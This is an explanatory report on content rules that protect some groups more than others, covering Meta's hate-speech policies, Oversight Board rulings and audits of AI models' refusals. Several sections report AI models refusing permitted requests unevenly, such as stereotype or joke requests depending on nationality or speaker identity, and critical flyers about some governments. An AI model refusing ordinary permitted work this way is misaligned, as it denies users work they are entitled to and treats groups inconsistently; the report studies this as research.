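# Content rules that protect some groups more than others, and whether people accept them as fair

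## What are asymmetric content rules, and what does it mean to call them legitimate?

An asymmetric content rule allows content about one group or person that it forbids about a comparable one. Social media companies have such rules for what users may post, and AI developers have them for what their models will write. Some of these rules are published, while others exist only as patterns in what moderators remove or what a model declines to produce. They cause arguments because a rule that shields one group from ridicule but not another can look like protection of the vulnerable to some people and like a double standard to others.

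*Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) gives a simple example, comparing two prompts to an AI model that differed only in the nationality they named. The model answered one with "I won't generate stereotypes about Mexican people" and the other with "Here are some common stereotypes about French people". This difference fits a broader pattern. The researchers tested 21 nationalities with the same 800 request templates on three models that are now old (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B). Mexicans were among the three most-refused nationalities on every model, and the French were consistently among the least-refused.

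### Platforms that remove posts, and models that refuse to write

Social media platforms apply content rules to posts that people have already published. *Content Moderation Justice and Fairness on Social Media* (Cai, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes how companies write policies, including rules, standards, terms of service and community guidelines, to guide human moderators and algorithms. These moderators and algorithms remove offending posts and penalize the people who wrote them. Penalties range from a warning to a permanent ban. Many of the algorithms are classifiers, programs that score how likely a post is to break a rule. Facebook and Twitter (now X) enforce their rules centrally, with paid moderators. Reddit and Twitch leave much of the work to volunteers who moderate particular communities, so one Reddit community can remove a joke that another allows.

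An AI model's refusal comes before any text exists. A model can also refuse without saying so, by supplying a milder joke than the one someone asked for. Developers influence refusals at several points. They filter the data a model learns from, then fine-tune the model by training it further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers steer the training. They can run separate filter models that screen the request or the answer, and Google lets developers who build on Gemini choose how strict some of those filters are. A developer can also place standing instructions, called a system prompt, ahead of every conversation. A user who gets a refusal usually can't tell which of these layers produced it.

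This makes a model's rules harder to pin down than a platform's. A moderator who removes a post can point to a clause in a policy, but a model's refusal may not be based on any clause, and its behavior can change from one attempt to the next. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) tested this on image editing by sending GPT and Gemini the same picture with the same request five times. Gemini gave consistent results, while GPT's refusals were less predictable. Such a "rule" amounts to a probability of refusal, and checking whether it favors one group takes many requests.

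### Written, enforcement and outcome asymmetry

Complaints about double standards often mix up three situations that call for different evidence.

A written asymmetry is a difference in how the text of a policy treats groups. Suppose a platform bans jokes about women's intelligence but not men's. Anyone can confirm the asymmetry by reading the policy, and it exists regardless of which posts the platform removes.

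An enforcement asymmetry occurs when moderators or machines apply the same written rule differently to comparable cases. For example, a policy might ban comparing any religious group to insects, but moderators might remove the comparison when it is about Hindus and leave it up when it is about Mormons. Reading the policy won't reveal the problem, because the text treats all religious groups the same. The usual way to find it is a swap test, an audit that changes only the group or person named in a post or request and compares the results.

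An outcome asymmetry is a difference in how often groups end up sanctioned or protected, and it can occur even when enforcement is perfectly even. Suppose a platform deletes every post that contains a certain slur. Two rival football clubs have the same number of fans, but one club's fans use the slur four times as often, so they lose four times as many posts. They are right that they lose more, but the totals can't show that moderators treat them differently. Equal totals can also hide uneven enforcement. If moderators let three quarters of that club's violations pass but deleted all of the rival's, both sides would lose the same number of posts.

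All of these definitions depend on the word "comparable", and much of the disagreement is about which cases count as comparable. Someone who thinks a joke about poor people does more damage than a joke about rich people will say the two aren't comparable. To call a rule asymmetric is to say that it distinguishes between groups, whether or not the distinction is a good one.

### Target and speaker

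The target of a piece of content is the group or person it is about, and the speaker is whoever says it or asks for it. The French and Mexican requests differ only in their target, but a rule can also depend on the speaker, as when a platform lets members of a group use a slur that it bans for everyone else.

Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, varied the identities of both the speaker and the target. One request asked for a joke for a satirical Twitter thread, with an Asian speaker attacking a White target for being stupid. The model wrote one about a man who stares at a can of orange juice because the label reads "concentrate". When the researchers swapped the two identities, the model refused. This comparison is less clean than the one about stereotypes because the swap changes both who does the mocking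 and who is mocked.

To separate the two, Kim and colleagues also sent requests that named a target and no speaker. Write RR(B) for the refusal rate on those requests when B is the target, and RR(A→B) for the refusal rate when A is the speaker and B the target. The speaker effect is then

SE(A→B) = RR(A→B) − RR(B),

which is positive when naming A as the speaker makes a refusal more likely. Their headline measure, the asymmetric refusal rate, is the absolute difference between RR(A→B) and RR(B→A). Substituting the definition of the speaker effect splits that difference into two parts:

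RR(A→B) − RR(B→A) = [RR(B) − RR(A)] + [SE(A→B) − SE(B→A)].

The RR terms give the part of the asymmetry that comes from the target, and the SE terms give the part that comes from the speaker. For example, suppose a model refuses 50% of jokes about B and 30% of jokes about A when the request names no speaker. Naming A as the speaker raises the refusal rate for jokes about B to 60%, and naming B as the speaker lowers the rate for jokes about A to 25%. The asymmetric refusal rate is 35 percentage points (60 − 25), of which 20 come from the target (50 − 30) and 15 from the speaker (10 + 5).

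The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes about bisexual people 20 percentage points more often when the request said the teller was straight. Naming a janitor as the teller lowered refusals by about 15 points across the pairs tested. Kim and colleagues object to both results because they think the model should react to the request, not to an identity. A defender could reply that a joke's meaning depends partly on who tells it.

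The speaker in these experiments is a character in the request, so the model always has the speaker's identity. On a platform, moderators mostly don't know an account holder's race or religion. They can apply a rule about targets just by reading the post, but a rule about speakers also makes them guess the author's identity, which creates more opportunities for error.

### Two meanings of "legitimate"

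People who call a content rule illegitimate may mean that the company had no right to impose it, or that users don't accept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) calls the first concept normative and the second descriptive. In the best-known descriptive account, by the sociologist Max Weber, an authority is legitimate when the people under it believe in it, whether because of tradition, faith in its leaders or trust in its legality. On this view, researchers can measure legitimacy with a survey. For content rules, the corresponding idea is perceived legitimacy, meaning whether the people under a rule believe that its maker has the right to decide and decides properly.

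An authority has normative legitimacy if it is in fact justified, whatever anyone believes. Philosophers disagree about the test. Joseph Raz holds that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment. By that test, a platform's authority would be justified if users who already have reason not to degrade each other did so less under its rules than they would without them. John Rawls holds that legitimacy demands less than justice, so an institution can be legitimate and still unjust. By analogy, a company could have the right to set rules for its site and still adopt a bad asymmetric rule.

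Philosophers developed ideas about legitimacy mainly for states, which can imprison people. A platform can only delete posts and close accounts, and its users can leave, so it may need less justification than a government does. That argument weakens as a platform grows and becomes harder to leave.

The two concepts are related. The political theorist David Beetham argued that power is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs, which requires more than their approval. The philosopher Tommie Shelby points out that political institutions often lack legitimacy in the eyes of oppressed minorities because those minorities correctly see the social order as unjust. Their lack of faith is then evidence about the institution, and the authorities can't treat it as just a communication problem.

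Perceived legitimacy matters to companies in practice because it can affect whether users think they have to follow the rules. It is also different from perceived neutrality. In the survey behind Stanford HAI's *Algorithms and the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation* (2022), U.S. Facebook users rated algorithms as the most impartial way to make moderation decisions, but rated expert panels as more legitimate.

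### Fair procedures

Much of the research on perceived legitimacy starts by asking why people obey ordinary laws when nobody is watching. In *Why People Obey the Law*, the psychologist Tom Tyler answered that they do so mainly because they believe in respecting legitimate authority, and much less because they fear punishment. His 1990 study compared three influences on everyday compliance. According to his 2001 article *Obeying the Law in America*, people's own sense of right and wrong had the strongest influence, followed by the legitimacy of the authorities and then the risk of getting caught.

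Tyler argues that an authority seems legitimate largely because of procedural justice, which is the fairness of how it reaches decisions rather than of the results. He interviewed people at a Chicago traffic court where judges commonly dismissed minor cases if the driver turned up in person. These drivers left with no fine and no record, but they were angry because they had wanted to present their evidence and get a ruling on the ticket. A similar case on a platform might be a post that reappears after an appeal with no word about whether it broke a rule.

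Tyler names four things that people typically look for in a procedure:

- a chance to give their side before the decision
- neutrality, which includes applying rules consistently
- treatment with dignity and respect
- a sense that the authorities are honest and have considered their needs

Some of the evidence on legitimacy measures behavior, not just what people tell interviewers. Tyler, in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, reports a study of Australians whom police had arrested for drunk driving. Over the next two years police rearrested 3.3% of those who viewed the law as highly legitimate and 15.6% of those who did not, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, reviews the wider literature and finds the effect of fair procedure robust across many countries and settings. But the review also includes a California survey by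 Tyler and Yuen Huo with more mixed results. Trust in the authorities and fair treatment predicted whether people accepted a decision far better than the fairness of the outcome did (standardized coefficients of 0.46 and 0.32, against 0.09), but all three coefficients were small for compliance, between 0.06 and 0.12. Critics have argued that the causation runs the other way, with people judging a procedure fair because they already trust whoever runs it. MacCoun thinks it almost surely runs in both directions.

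Another psychologist, Gerald Leventhal, proposed in 1976 a list of criteria by which people judge procedures:

- consistency: the procedure works the same way for different people and at different times
- bias suppression: the decision-maker's own interests and prejudices stay out of it
- accuracy: decisions rest on good information
- correctability: someone can reverse a mistake
- representativeness: the process reflects the concerns of the people it affects
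- ethicality: the process fits basic moral standards

Cai and colleagues use the first four to define justice in content moderation.

The consistency criterion doesn't rule out every asymmetric rule. Unequal enforcement violates it directly, but unequal protection written into a rule need not, because moderators can apply a ban on jokes about women to every user on every day while leaving men unprotected. An objection to that policy has to rest on another criterion on the list. Perhaps its writers let their own sympathies decide which groups to protect, which is a failure of bias suppression, or perhaps unequal protection is simply wrong, which is a matter of ethicality. Users probably don't make this distinction. Someone who sees a joke about one group removed and the same joke about another left up is likely to call that inconsistent, whether or not a policy explains it.

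### When justification and acceptance come apart

People may reject a rule that has good reasons behind it, sometimes because they never hear the reasons. Cai and colleagues note that many users complain of removals without a clear explanation and don't know what triggered them. But explanation has limits. The psychologist Linda Skitka found that people pay less attention to process when they hold a "moral mandate", a firm belief that a particular outcome is required. When participants had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, they considered a guilty verdict unfair however fair the trial had been. A person who believes on principle that every group deserves identical protection may react to an unequal rule the same way, however carefully the company consulted people before writing it. MacCoun is unsure how far this extends, because litigants care intensely about winning their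 own cases and still respond to fair treatment.

Fair procedures also do less to make people accept decisions if they don't feel part of the larger community. In a survey of union members, fair procedure was generally associated with willingness to accept a supervisor's decision, but not among members who identified strongly with their ethnic minority and weakly with American society. Platforms may have a similar problem with users who think the company belongs to the other side.

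The opposite failure, in which people accept an unjustified rule, is harder to notice because nobody complains. Legitimacy itself can cause it. Herbert Kelman and Lee Hamilton, whom Tyler cites, argued that once people authorize someone to decide what is appropriate, they stop judging the matter for themselves and follow a duty to obey instead of their usual moral principles. Users who trust a company's safety team may never ask why its list of protected groups includes some groups and not others.

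Another route is a procedure that only looks fair. MacCoun describes a lawsuit in which the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that the client wanted a day in court. The judge put on a robe, called the plaintiff into an empty courtroom and listened as the plaintiff told the story from the witness chair. The plaintiff then accepted the settlement. An appeal form that never changes a decision could work similarly.

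Tyler has written that this psychological research does not address whether people ought to defer to authorities. MacCoun replies that researchers can still learn something useful without settling what is just, by checking whether people's beliefs about a procedure match what it actually does. For content rules, researchers would ask users how evenly they think a platform or a model treats different groups, then compare their answers with the results of swap tests.

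## Which groups do written rules protect, and which do they leave out?

Meta's rules for Facebook, Instagram and Threads are a good place to look for unequal protections in written rules because their history is well documented. In 2017 journalists obtained the secret internal rules of the company, then called Facebook. The change log in Meta (2024) lists 25 dated versions of the published Hate Speech policy between May 2018 and February 2024. On January 7, 2025, Meta rewrote the policy and renamed it Hateful Conduct.

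### Whom the current policy protects

Meta's *Hateful Conduct*, as worded in late November 2026, bans direct attacks on people based on ten protected characteristics: race, ethnicity, caste, national origin, religious affiliation, sex, gender identity, sexual orientation, disability and serious disease. The list names characteristics rather than groups, so calling white people stupid breaks the same clause as calling Black people stupid, and the same goes for men and women or Christians and Muslims. But the list omits many traits, including wealth and political opinion, so a user may call rich people or conservatives stupid.

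Meta partially protects two traits, age and occupation. It protects age only when a post mentions it together with a protected characteristic, so it protects elderly women but not the elderly in general. Occupation works similarly, although Meta promises only "some protections" and doesn't specify which.

Meta sorts the banned attacks into two tiers of severity. Tier 1 includes comparing people to insects or viruses, calling them murderers or sexual predators, hoping that they die, and using slurs against them. Tier 2 covers lesser attacks, such as insults about intelligence or honesty, cursing, and calls to exclude people from jobs, politics or public places. Meta protects refugees, migrants, immigrants and asylum seekers from Tier 1 attacks only. A user may not write that migrants are cockroaches, but may write that migrants are stupid or that a town should let none of them in. Both of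 those permitted statements would break the rules if they were about Mexicans, because national origin is on the main list.

Tier 1 also has an exception for groups that make up less than half of a protected group. The outcome of a September 2026 Oversight Board case, *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, depended on whether this exception applied. Meta created the Board to review its content decisions, and the Board's rulings on individual posts are binding on the company. The post was an AI-generated video of a Scottish councillor who appeared to say "Refugees are welcome here, even if they rape our women", adding that white people do the same. Meta had left it up. According to the Oversight Board's *Board to Examine AI Impersonation of British Politician*, Meta's specialists read the line as a claim about some refugees, not all or most of them. A majority of the Board read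 it as an accusation against refugees as a whole and ordered Meta to remove the video. A minority thought the video attacked the politician's supposed views, not refugees as a group, and would have left it up.

The policy also protects people but not "concepts or institutions". A user may write that Islam is evil but not that Muslims are evil. Meta makes an exception when an attack on a belief or practice could soon contribute to violence, threats or discrimination against the people who hold it. It judges that risk by signs such as a coming election or recent violence against the group. Critics of a religion need this distinction to make their arguments, but it also lets a hostile writer make much the same point by attacking the religion instead of its followers.

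### Where the text names particular groups

Some clauses name specific groups. Meta's examples of dehumanizing speech include comparing Black people to apes, Jewish people to rats, Muslims to pigs, and Mexicans to worms. A separate clause on harmful stereotypes lists Blackface, Holocaust denial, the claim that Jewish people control finance or the media, references to Dalits (members of India's lowest castes) as menial laborers, and comparisons of Black people to farm equipment. Neither list has an example about white people, men, or Christians.

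The rule against comparing people to animals isn't limited to its examples, so comparing white people to rats should break it too. The stereotype clause, however, applies only to stereotypes "historically linked to intimidation or violence". Meta's definition of a slur also refers to historical discrimination, though only as something that is often present. Both tests are worded neutrally, but attacks on groups with a history of persecution will meet them more often, which makes the written rules mildly asymmetric.

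The exceptions for gender and sexual orientation instead reduce protection. Meta bans allegations of mental illness against protected groups but permits them "when based on gender or sexual orientation". A user may therefore write that gay people are mentally ill but may not write that Catholics are. The exception would also allow a user to call straight people mentally ill, so it treats all sexual orientations alike but protects them less than religion. Meta's stated reasons, "political and religious discourse about transgenderism and homosexuality" and the casual use of words like "weird", leave little doubt that the company had transgender and gay people in mind.

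Meta makes other exceptions for speech about sex, gender and sexual orientation that it does not make for speech about race or religion. Users may argue for keeping women or men out of military, police and teaching jobs. They may argue for the same limits on gay people if they base the argument on religious belief. They may also call for excluding people by sex or gender from restrooms, sports leagues and some schools, and may curse at a gender after a romantic break-up.

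### White men and black children

*Facebook's secret censorship rules protect white men from hate speech* (Angwin and Grassegger, 2017), an investigation for the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, was the best account of Facebook's rules before the company published them. It drew on internal documents, including a training slide on which moderators had to pick which of three groups Facebook protected from hate speech. The choices were female drivers, black children and white men, and the correct answer was white men.

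Facebook had nearly the same list of protected characteristics as now, without caste or age. It reached the answer on the slide with a rule about subsets. A moderator broke the description of the target into its traits and checked each one:

- White men: race is protected and sex is protected, so Facebook protected the group.
- Black children: race is protected but age was not, so the group was only a subset of a protected group, and users had much more freedom to attack it.
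- Female drivers: sex is protected but driving is not, so this too was a subset.

Facebook protected the target of a post only if every trait used to describe it was on the list of protected traits. Black children were therefore not protected, because age was not on the list, even though Facebook protected black people as a group.

The rule treated races identically, although the slide made it look like a preference for white people. It would have protected "black men" and left out "white children", because protection depended on which traits were combined. According to a person familiar with the decision, Facebook chose the rule because subgroups such as female drivers didn't seem especially sensitive and the company's default was to allow speech.

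The rules could still produce lopsided results. After a terrorist attack in London, Clay Higgins, a U.S. congressman, called on Facebook for the killing of "radicalized" Muslims. Facebook left the post up because being radicalized is not a protected trait. When Didi Delgado, a poet and Black Lives Matter activist, wrote that "All white people are racist", Facebook deleted the post and disabled Delgado's account for seven days. Writers could avoid the rule by adding an adjective, and the people most likely to be punished were those who made sweeping statements about a race, including activists writing about racism.

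People could also disagree about which group a post targeted under the rule. In 2015 Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, posted a call to stop Muslims from entering the United States. Facebook banned calls to exclude a religious group, but Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, allowed the post as political discourse. One person close to the company's decisions told Angwin and Grassegger that Trump may also have benefited from the subset rule, because one could read the post as targeting only Muslim immigrants.

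After Syrian refugees began arriving in Europe, Facebook made migrants a "quasi-protected" category, which shielded them from dehumanizing generalizations and calls for violence but not from calls for exclusion. Moderators were to allow posts that called migrants "filthy" but remove posts that called them "filth", because Facebook considered the noun dehumanizing and the adjective only degrading.

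Danielle Citron, a law professor, told Angwin and Grassegger that this color-blind approach would "protect the people who least need it". Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of policy, answered that the company wanted consistent standards worldwide and that such policies "do not always lead to perfect outcomes". Citron objects to the symmetric list of characteristics, and her objection would apply even without the subset rule, because dropping that rule would have protected black and white children alike.

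ProPublica's *Facebook’s Uneven Enforcement of Hate Speech Rules*, published later in 2017, reported that Facebook had added age to its protected characteristics. This change protected black children, but attacks on poor children, beautiful women or Indian taxi drivers were still allowed. Facebook's current clause on occupation would give the taxi drivers some protection. Poor children still have none, because neither poverty nor age by itself is a protected characteristic.

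### A change in priorities, not in the text

In 2020 Facebook began to enforce its rules differently for different groups without changing whom its written policy protected. Dwoskin, Tiku and Kelly (2020), in *Facebook will start policing anti-Black hate speech more aggressively than anti-White comments*, described internal documents about a project called WoW, short for "worst of the worst". Engineers scored types of attack by their likely harm, so that the software gave higher priority to removing "Gay people are disgusting" than "Men are pigs". They also stopped the software from automatically deleting contemptuous comments about white people, men and Americans. Such comments still broke the rules, and users could still report them, but Facebook deleted about 10,000 fewer posts a day. Chapman (2020) reported for Agence France-Presse that the company confirmed the shift in December 2020.

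A year later, Dwoskin, Tiku and Timberg published more of the research behind the project in *The Washington Post*. According to one document from April 2020, roughly 90% of the "hate speech" subject to takedown consisted of contempt, inferiority or disgust aimed at white people and men. It's unclear what period this covers, and the figure describes what Facebook acted on, not what people were posting. The researchers traced the imbalance to several causes:

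- The rules made no distinction between targets.
- Facebook didn't let the software delete many slurs automatically, because it couldn't tell hostile uses from friendly ones within a group.
- The software concentrated on common, mild phrases such as "men are pigs" and missed rarer, harsher posts.

Only the first of these is part of the written rule. The others are choices about automation that would have skewed the results under almost any wording of the rule.

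In 2019, Facebook had also asked more than 10,000 users to rate 75 hateful posts. Five of the ten posts they rated worst attacked Black people and two attacked LGBTQ people. The other three were violent comments about women, Mexicans and white people. The researchers expected resistance from executives, so they also visited self-identified white conservatives in Southern states and found similar views.

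They then proposed that the software automatically remove hate speech against only the five groups that users' ratings suggested faced the most severe attacks: Black, Jewish, Muslim, LGBTQ and multiracial people. Direct threats against anyone would still be removed. Executives rejected this in February 2020. Joel Kaplan, the vice president for global public policy, and others thought the plan protected too few groups, since it would have ended automatic deletion of attacks on Mexicans and women. A document prepared for Kaplan also warned of resistance from "conservative partners". The executives approved only the part that reduced automatic protection for white people, men and Americans. Facebook made this change in its software, where users could not read it.

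### What Meta changed in January 2025

The January 2025 revision kept all ten protected characteristics but narrowed what counts as an attack. The table compares the February 2024 text with the one in force in November 2026.

| What a user might post | February 2024 text | Current text | Does the current rule vary by group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A race or religion is stupid | Banned | Banned | No |
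| A group is mentally ill | Banned | Banned, except on the basis of gender or sexual orientation | Yes: weaker protection for gay and transgender people |
| A group are thieves | Banned, including about migrants | Banned for protected characteristics only | Yes: migrants are left out |
| A group does not exist | Banned | No rule | No, though disputes mostly concern transgender people |
| A group should not teach | Banned | Allowed on the basis of gender, and of sexual orientation when the argument is religious | Yes |
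| "I hate" a group | Banned | No longer listed | No |
| Women are household objects | Banned by name | Example deleted | Partly: comparing Black people to farm equipment is still banned by name |
| Holocaust denial, Blackface | Banned | Banned | Yes: the text names particular stereotypes |

The row about thieves shows that a group can lose protection even when the clause about it stays the same. Meta protected migrants only from the most severe attacks both before and after the revision. But the old text put ordinary crimes such as theft in Tier 1, and the new text puts "basic criminality" in Tier 2, which doesn't cover migrants. Similarly, the old text banned comparisons to filth under Tier 1, while the new text mentions "dirtiness" only as a Tier 2 insult. Both "filthy" and "filth" are therefore probably now allowed about migrants, which would end the 2017 distinction between them.

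Although other edits loosened the rules, the ban on political exclusion now also covers arguing for a group's incarceration, which the 2024 text didn't mention.

Meta says the new exceptions leave room for speech that people use in political and religious debate, on topics such as transgender rights, immigration and homosexuality. It also deleted a statement from the policy's introduction that hate speech creates "an environment of intimidation and exclusion" and sometimes promotes offline violence. Some of the exceptions weren't new, because before 2025 Meta had already instructed moderators, in unpublished guidance, to allow calls for gender-based exclusion from sports, and had let specialist teams allow such calls about bathrooms. Meta said that publishing these exceptions made the rules more transparent and easier to enforce. That is a fair point about the sports exception, since the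 earlier public rules included a protection that moderators didn't apply. But transparency doesn't explain why Meta now lets users call gay people mentally ill, which it used to ban explicitly.

GLAAD, an LGBTQ advocacy group, says the revision removed many protections for transgender people, and objects to its use of the words "transgenderism" and "homosexuality". Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports a finding by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025. Meta denies a similar charge about antisemitic posts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Any such increase would be hard to attribute to the new wording, because in the same month Meta cut back its automated search for less severe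 violations and began to rely more on users' reports. The ban on Holocaust denial, for example, did not change, so a rise in those posts would suggest a problem with enforcement.

### The Board divides over two videos

In April 2025 the Oversight Board ruled on two posts that tested the old and new policies. In the first, a woman films herself confronting a transgender woman in a university's women's bathroom, and the caption calls the transgender woman a "male student who thinks he's a girl". The second shows a transgender girl winning a state-level track race, names her, and uses a similar phrase. About 43,000 people had viewed the first post and 140,000 the second. Meta had left both up, and the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) upheld those decisions by a majority.

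All the members agreed that neither post broke the new policy, but they disagreed about the old one. The 2024 text banned statements that a protected group doesn't exist, and the majority thought this covered only categorical denials, such as a claim that no one is transgender. The minority thought that describing transgender women as males who "think" they are female, with no qualification, treated every transgender identity as a delusion. They split the same way over whether the posts called for exclusion. The majority noted that nobody in either post asked for the transgender person to leave or be disqualified, while the minority thought exclusion was the obvious purpose of both.

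The Board's members also disagreed about harm. The Board judges Meta by international human rights law, under which restrictions on speech must be necessary and proportionate. The majority found that violence or discrimination was neither likely nor imminent as a result of the posts, and thought that suppressing such opinions would mostly drive the people who hold them to other platforms. It added that principles of non-discrimination don't forbid basing access to bathrooms or sports on biological sex, so arguing for such a rule can't by itself be incitement. The minority stressed that transgender people in the United States are four times more likely than others to suffer violent crime, and that the account behind the posts had links to earlier harassment and threats. It argued that waiting for proof of imminent violence would always mean acting too late.

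Some members of the majority thought human rights principles would allow Meta to ban misgendering (describing transgender people as a sex they don't identify with) if the ban was clear and consistently enforced, but didn't require a ban.

Meta restricts misgendering in its separate policy on bullying, but only for identifiable individuals. Private adults have to report the post themselves. The woman in the bathroom video hadn't done so, and Meta said it would have found a violation if she had. The athlete was under 18 and wouldn't normally have needed to report anything, but Meta classed the athlete as a voluntary public figure, which removed the protection. A majority of the Board accepted that classification and a minority rejected it. The whole Board was concerned about the burden self-reporting puts on targets and recommended letting users choose someone to report for them.

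The Board also criticized Meta for making the January changes hastily, departing from its usual procedure, and publishing nothing about any prior study of their effect on human rights. It asked Meta to identify and reduce the harm to LGBTQ users and to delete "transgenderism" from the policy, because the word suggests that being transgender is an ideology. It argued that Meta has to word its rules neutrally for them to be legitimate, for example by writing "discourse about gender identity and sexual orientation" instead. That edit would not change how much the exception allows.

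These recommendations don't bind Meta. In *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024, last updated June 2025), the company replied that it had assessed the risks before January and had taken into account safeguards such as its other policies and users' reports. It promised to consider new terminology but warned that clarity may sometimes require words that offend some people. The Advocate reported in March 2026 that Meta was still "assessing feasibility", and the word was still in the policy in late November 2026.

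## Do rules treat leaders and other public figures equally?

Meta's bullying rules generally allow harsher comments about people who are more public. For example, when Meta classed a teenage athlete as a voluntary public figure, the athlete lost a protection against misgendering that minors normally have. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, Meta treats public figures differently to leave room for open discussion of people who are in the news or have a large audience.

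Some protections cover everyone. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy, as worded in mid-2026, bans threats to publish anyone's home address or medical records, including a head of state's. Other protections are weaker for public figures. The policy bans calls for a private person's death, mockery of their illness, claims about sexually transmitted infections, and insults about their looks. It bans the same attacks on an adult public figure only if someone has "purposefully exposed" the figure to them, which roughly means putting the post in front of the figure.

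In 2021, Facebook worried that its rules left public figures too exposed. Its *Attacks on Public Figures* (2021) describes a plan to protect them from content that sexualizes or degrades them, without censoring political commentary. Facebook's *Definition of Public Figures* (2021) recommended a middle category, the "limited scope public figure", for journalists, human rights activists and people who became famous involuntarily. An actor who also campaigns for human rights doesn't qualify, because the actor's fame is broader. The current policy includes this category and gives its members additional protections that it also gives to minors and private adults.

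These rules classify people by how prominent they are and how they became prominent. They don't distinguish between leaders by country or party, so as written they allow the same criticism of a king, a president and an opposition leader.

### Extra review for prominent speakers

Prominence has the opposite effect when the public figure is the one posting. In 2021 Jeff Horwitz of The Wall Street Journal reported on cross-check, a Facebook system that shielded millions of accounts. It "exempted high-profile users from some or all" of the platform's rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Examining Meta's Cross-Check Program*. Meta said in *Requesting Oversight Board Guidance on Our Cross-Check System* (2021) that it built the system to prevent over-enforcement, meaning the removal of posts that don't break the rules.

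The scale of moderation gives that argument some force. Meta told the Oversight Board that it was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99% accuracy would produce a million mistakes daily. This is a reason to give some posts a second review, but it doesn't show whose posts should get one. Suppose software wrongly flags 1% of acceptable posts, and a second reviewer catches nine in ten of those errors for users on a list. Listed users then lose one acceptable post in a thousand and everyone else loses one in a hundred, although the written rules are the same for both. In the terms used earlier, this is an enforcement asymmetry that depends on the speaker.

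In an opinion published in December 2022, the Board found that the program seemed designed more for Meta's business than for the human rights commitments Meta had cited, in a passage quoted in Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board finds cross-check puts 'business concerns' ahead of human rights*. Posts that break the rules shouldn't keep collecting views just because a celebrity or business partner wrote them, the Board added, according to Bloomberg's *Meta's Oversight Board Criticizes 'Shortcomings' in Protection of VIP Accounts* (2022). This second objection seems stronger, because a famous author's post also reaches more people while it waits for review. The Board asked Meta to reduce the harm from such posts and to be open about who qualifies for the program.

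Extra review outlived the opinion. Meta renamed one part of it in April 2024, from Early Response Secondary Review to Secondary Sensitive Entity Review.

### Famous faces in AI video

Rules about insults barely address whether people may use AI to make pictures or videos of a famous person doing something that never happened. OpenAI faced this problem with Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos that it released in September 2025. Users made videos of Michael Jackson, Martin Luther King Jr. and the children's television host Mister Rogers doing outlandish things. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora, the viral AI video app* (2026) reports that OpenAI cracked down only after protests from family estates and an actors' union.

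Rules made in response to complaints protect people who have someone to complain for them. King and Jackson have estates, but most dead people, including most historical politicians, do not. A policy of responding to estates would therefore treat two equally famous dead people differently if only one had organized heirs.

These restrictions lasted only as long as Sora, whose closure OpenAI announced in March 2026 (AP, 2026). OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives April 26 as the end date for the app and September 24 for the API, which lets other software use the model. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, reported that the company also reversed its plans for video generation inside ChatGPT.

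For living politicians the rules are even harder to establish. Image tools can refuse unpredictably, as GPT did in *Physiognomy Revisited*, so one blocked picture of a president doesn't show that a rule forbids it. Platform rules are unclear too. The Oversight Board ordered Meta to remove the fake video of a Scottish councillor because of what it implied about refugees. That decision doesn't settle how far users may go in attributing invented statements to politicians. The best evidence on how AI systems treat living leaders concerns text.

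### Ten models and ten governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (July 2026) tested whether AI models criticize some governments more readily than others. It covered five jurisdictions the Board calls "restrictive", which enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five it calls "permissive", which have no such laws or don't enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). In each, the researchers named four targets: a high office, a named leader, a governing institution or party, and the government in general.

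They then filled these names into seven request templates:

- critical material: a protest flyer, and a satirical limerick
- yes-or-no opinions: whether the target has done a good job, whether there are good reasons to join a protest against it, and whether the user should support it
- violence: an argument that violence against the target is justified, and a satirical limerick depicting or endorsing such violence

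In March 2026, the researchers sent every request five times to each of ten models from six companies, for a total of 14,000 requests. Technical failures affected 476 of them, leaving 13,524 responses. The requests were in English and went through an API from an Australian internet address. The researchers counted evasions as refusals, including a flyer that praised its target and an opinion that weighed both sides without reaching an answer. Software classified the responses and agreed with human reviewers on 97% of a separate sample of 390.

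When asked for critical material, the models refused an average of 14% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 34% of those about restrictive ones. Rates varied widely between models. The table lists the eight models for which the Board gives individual figures, with the full version numbers that the Board shortens elsewhere.

| Model | Refused, permissive | Refused, restrictive |
|---|---|---|
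| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly 45% of requests about permissive jurisdictions and 65% of requests about restrictive ones.

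Three of the ten models show little or no gap between how often they refused to criticize permissive and restrictive governments. GPT-5.2 is one of the three, but it refused nearly a quarter of all requests. The gap can differ between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 3 Flash never refused, while its Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused to criticize permissive governments but refused to criticize restrictive ones 30% of the time.

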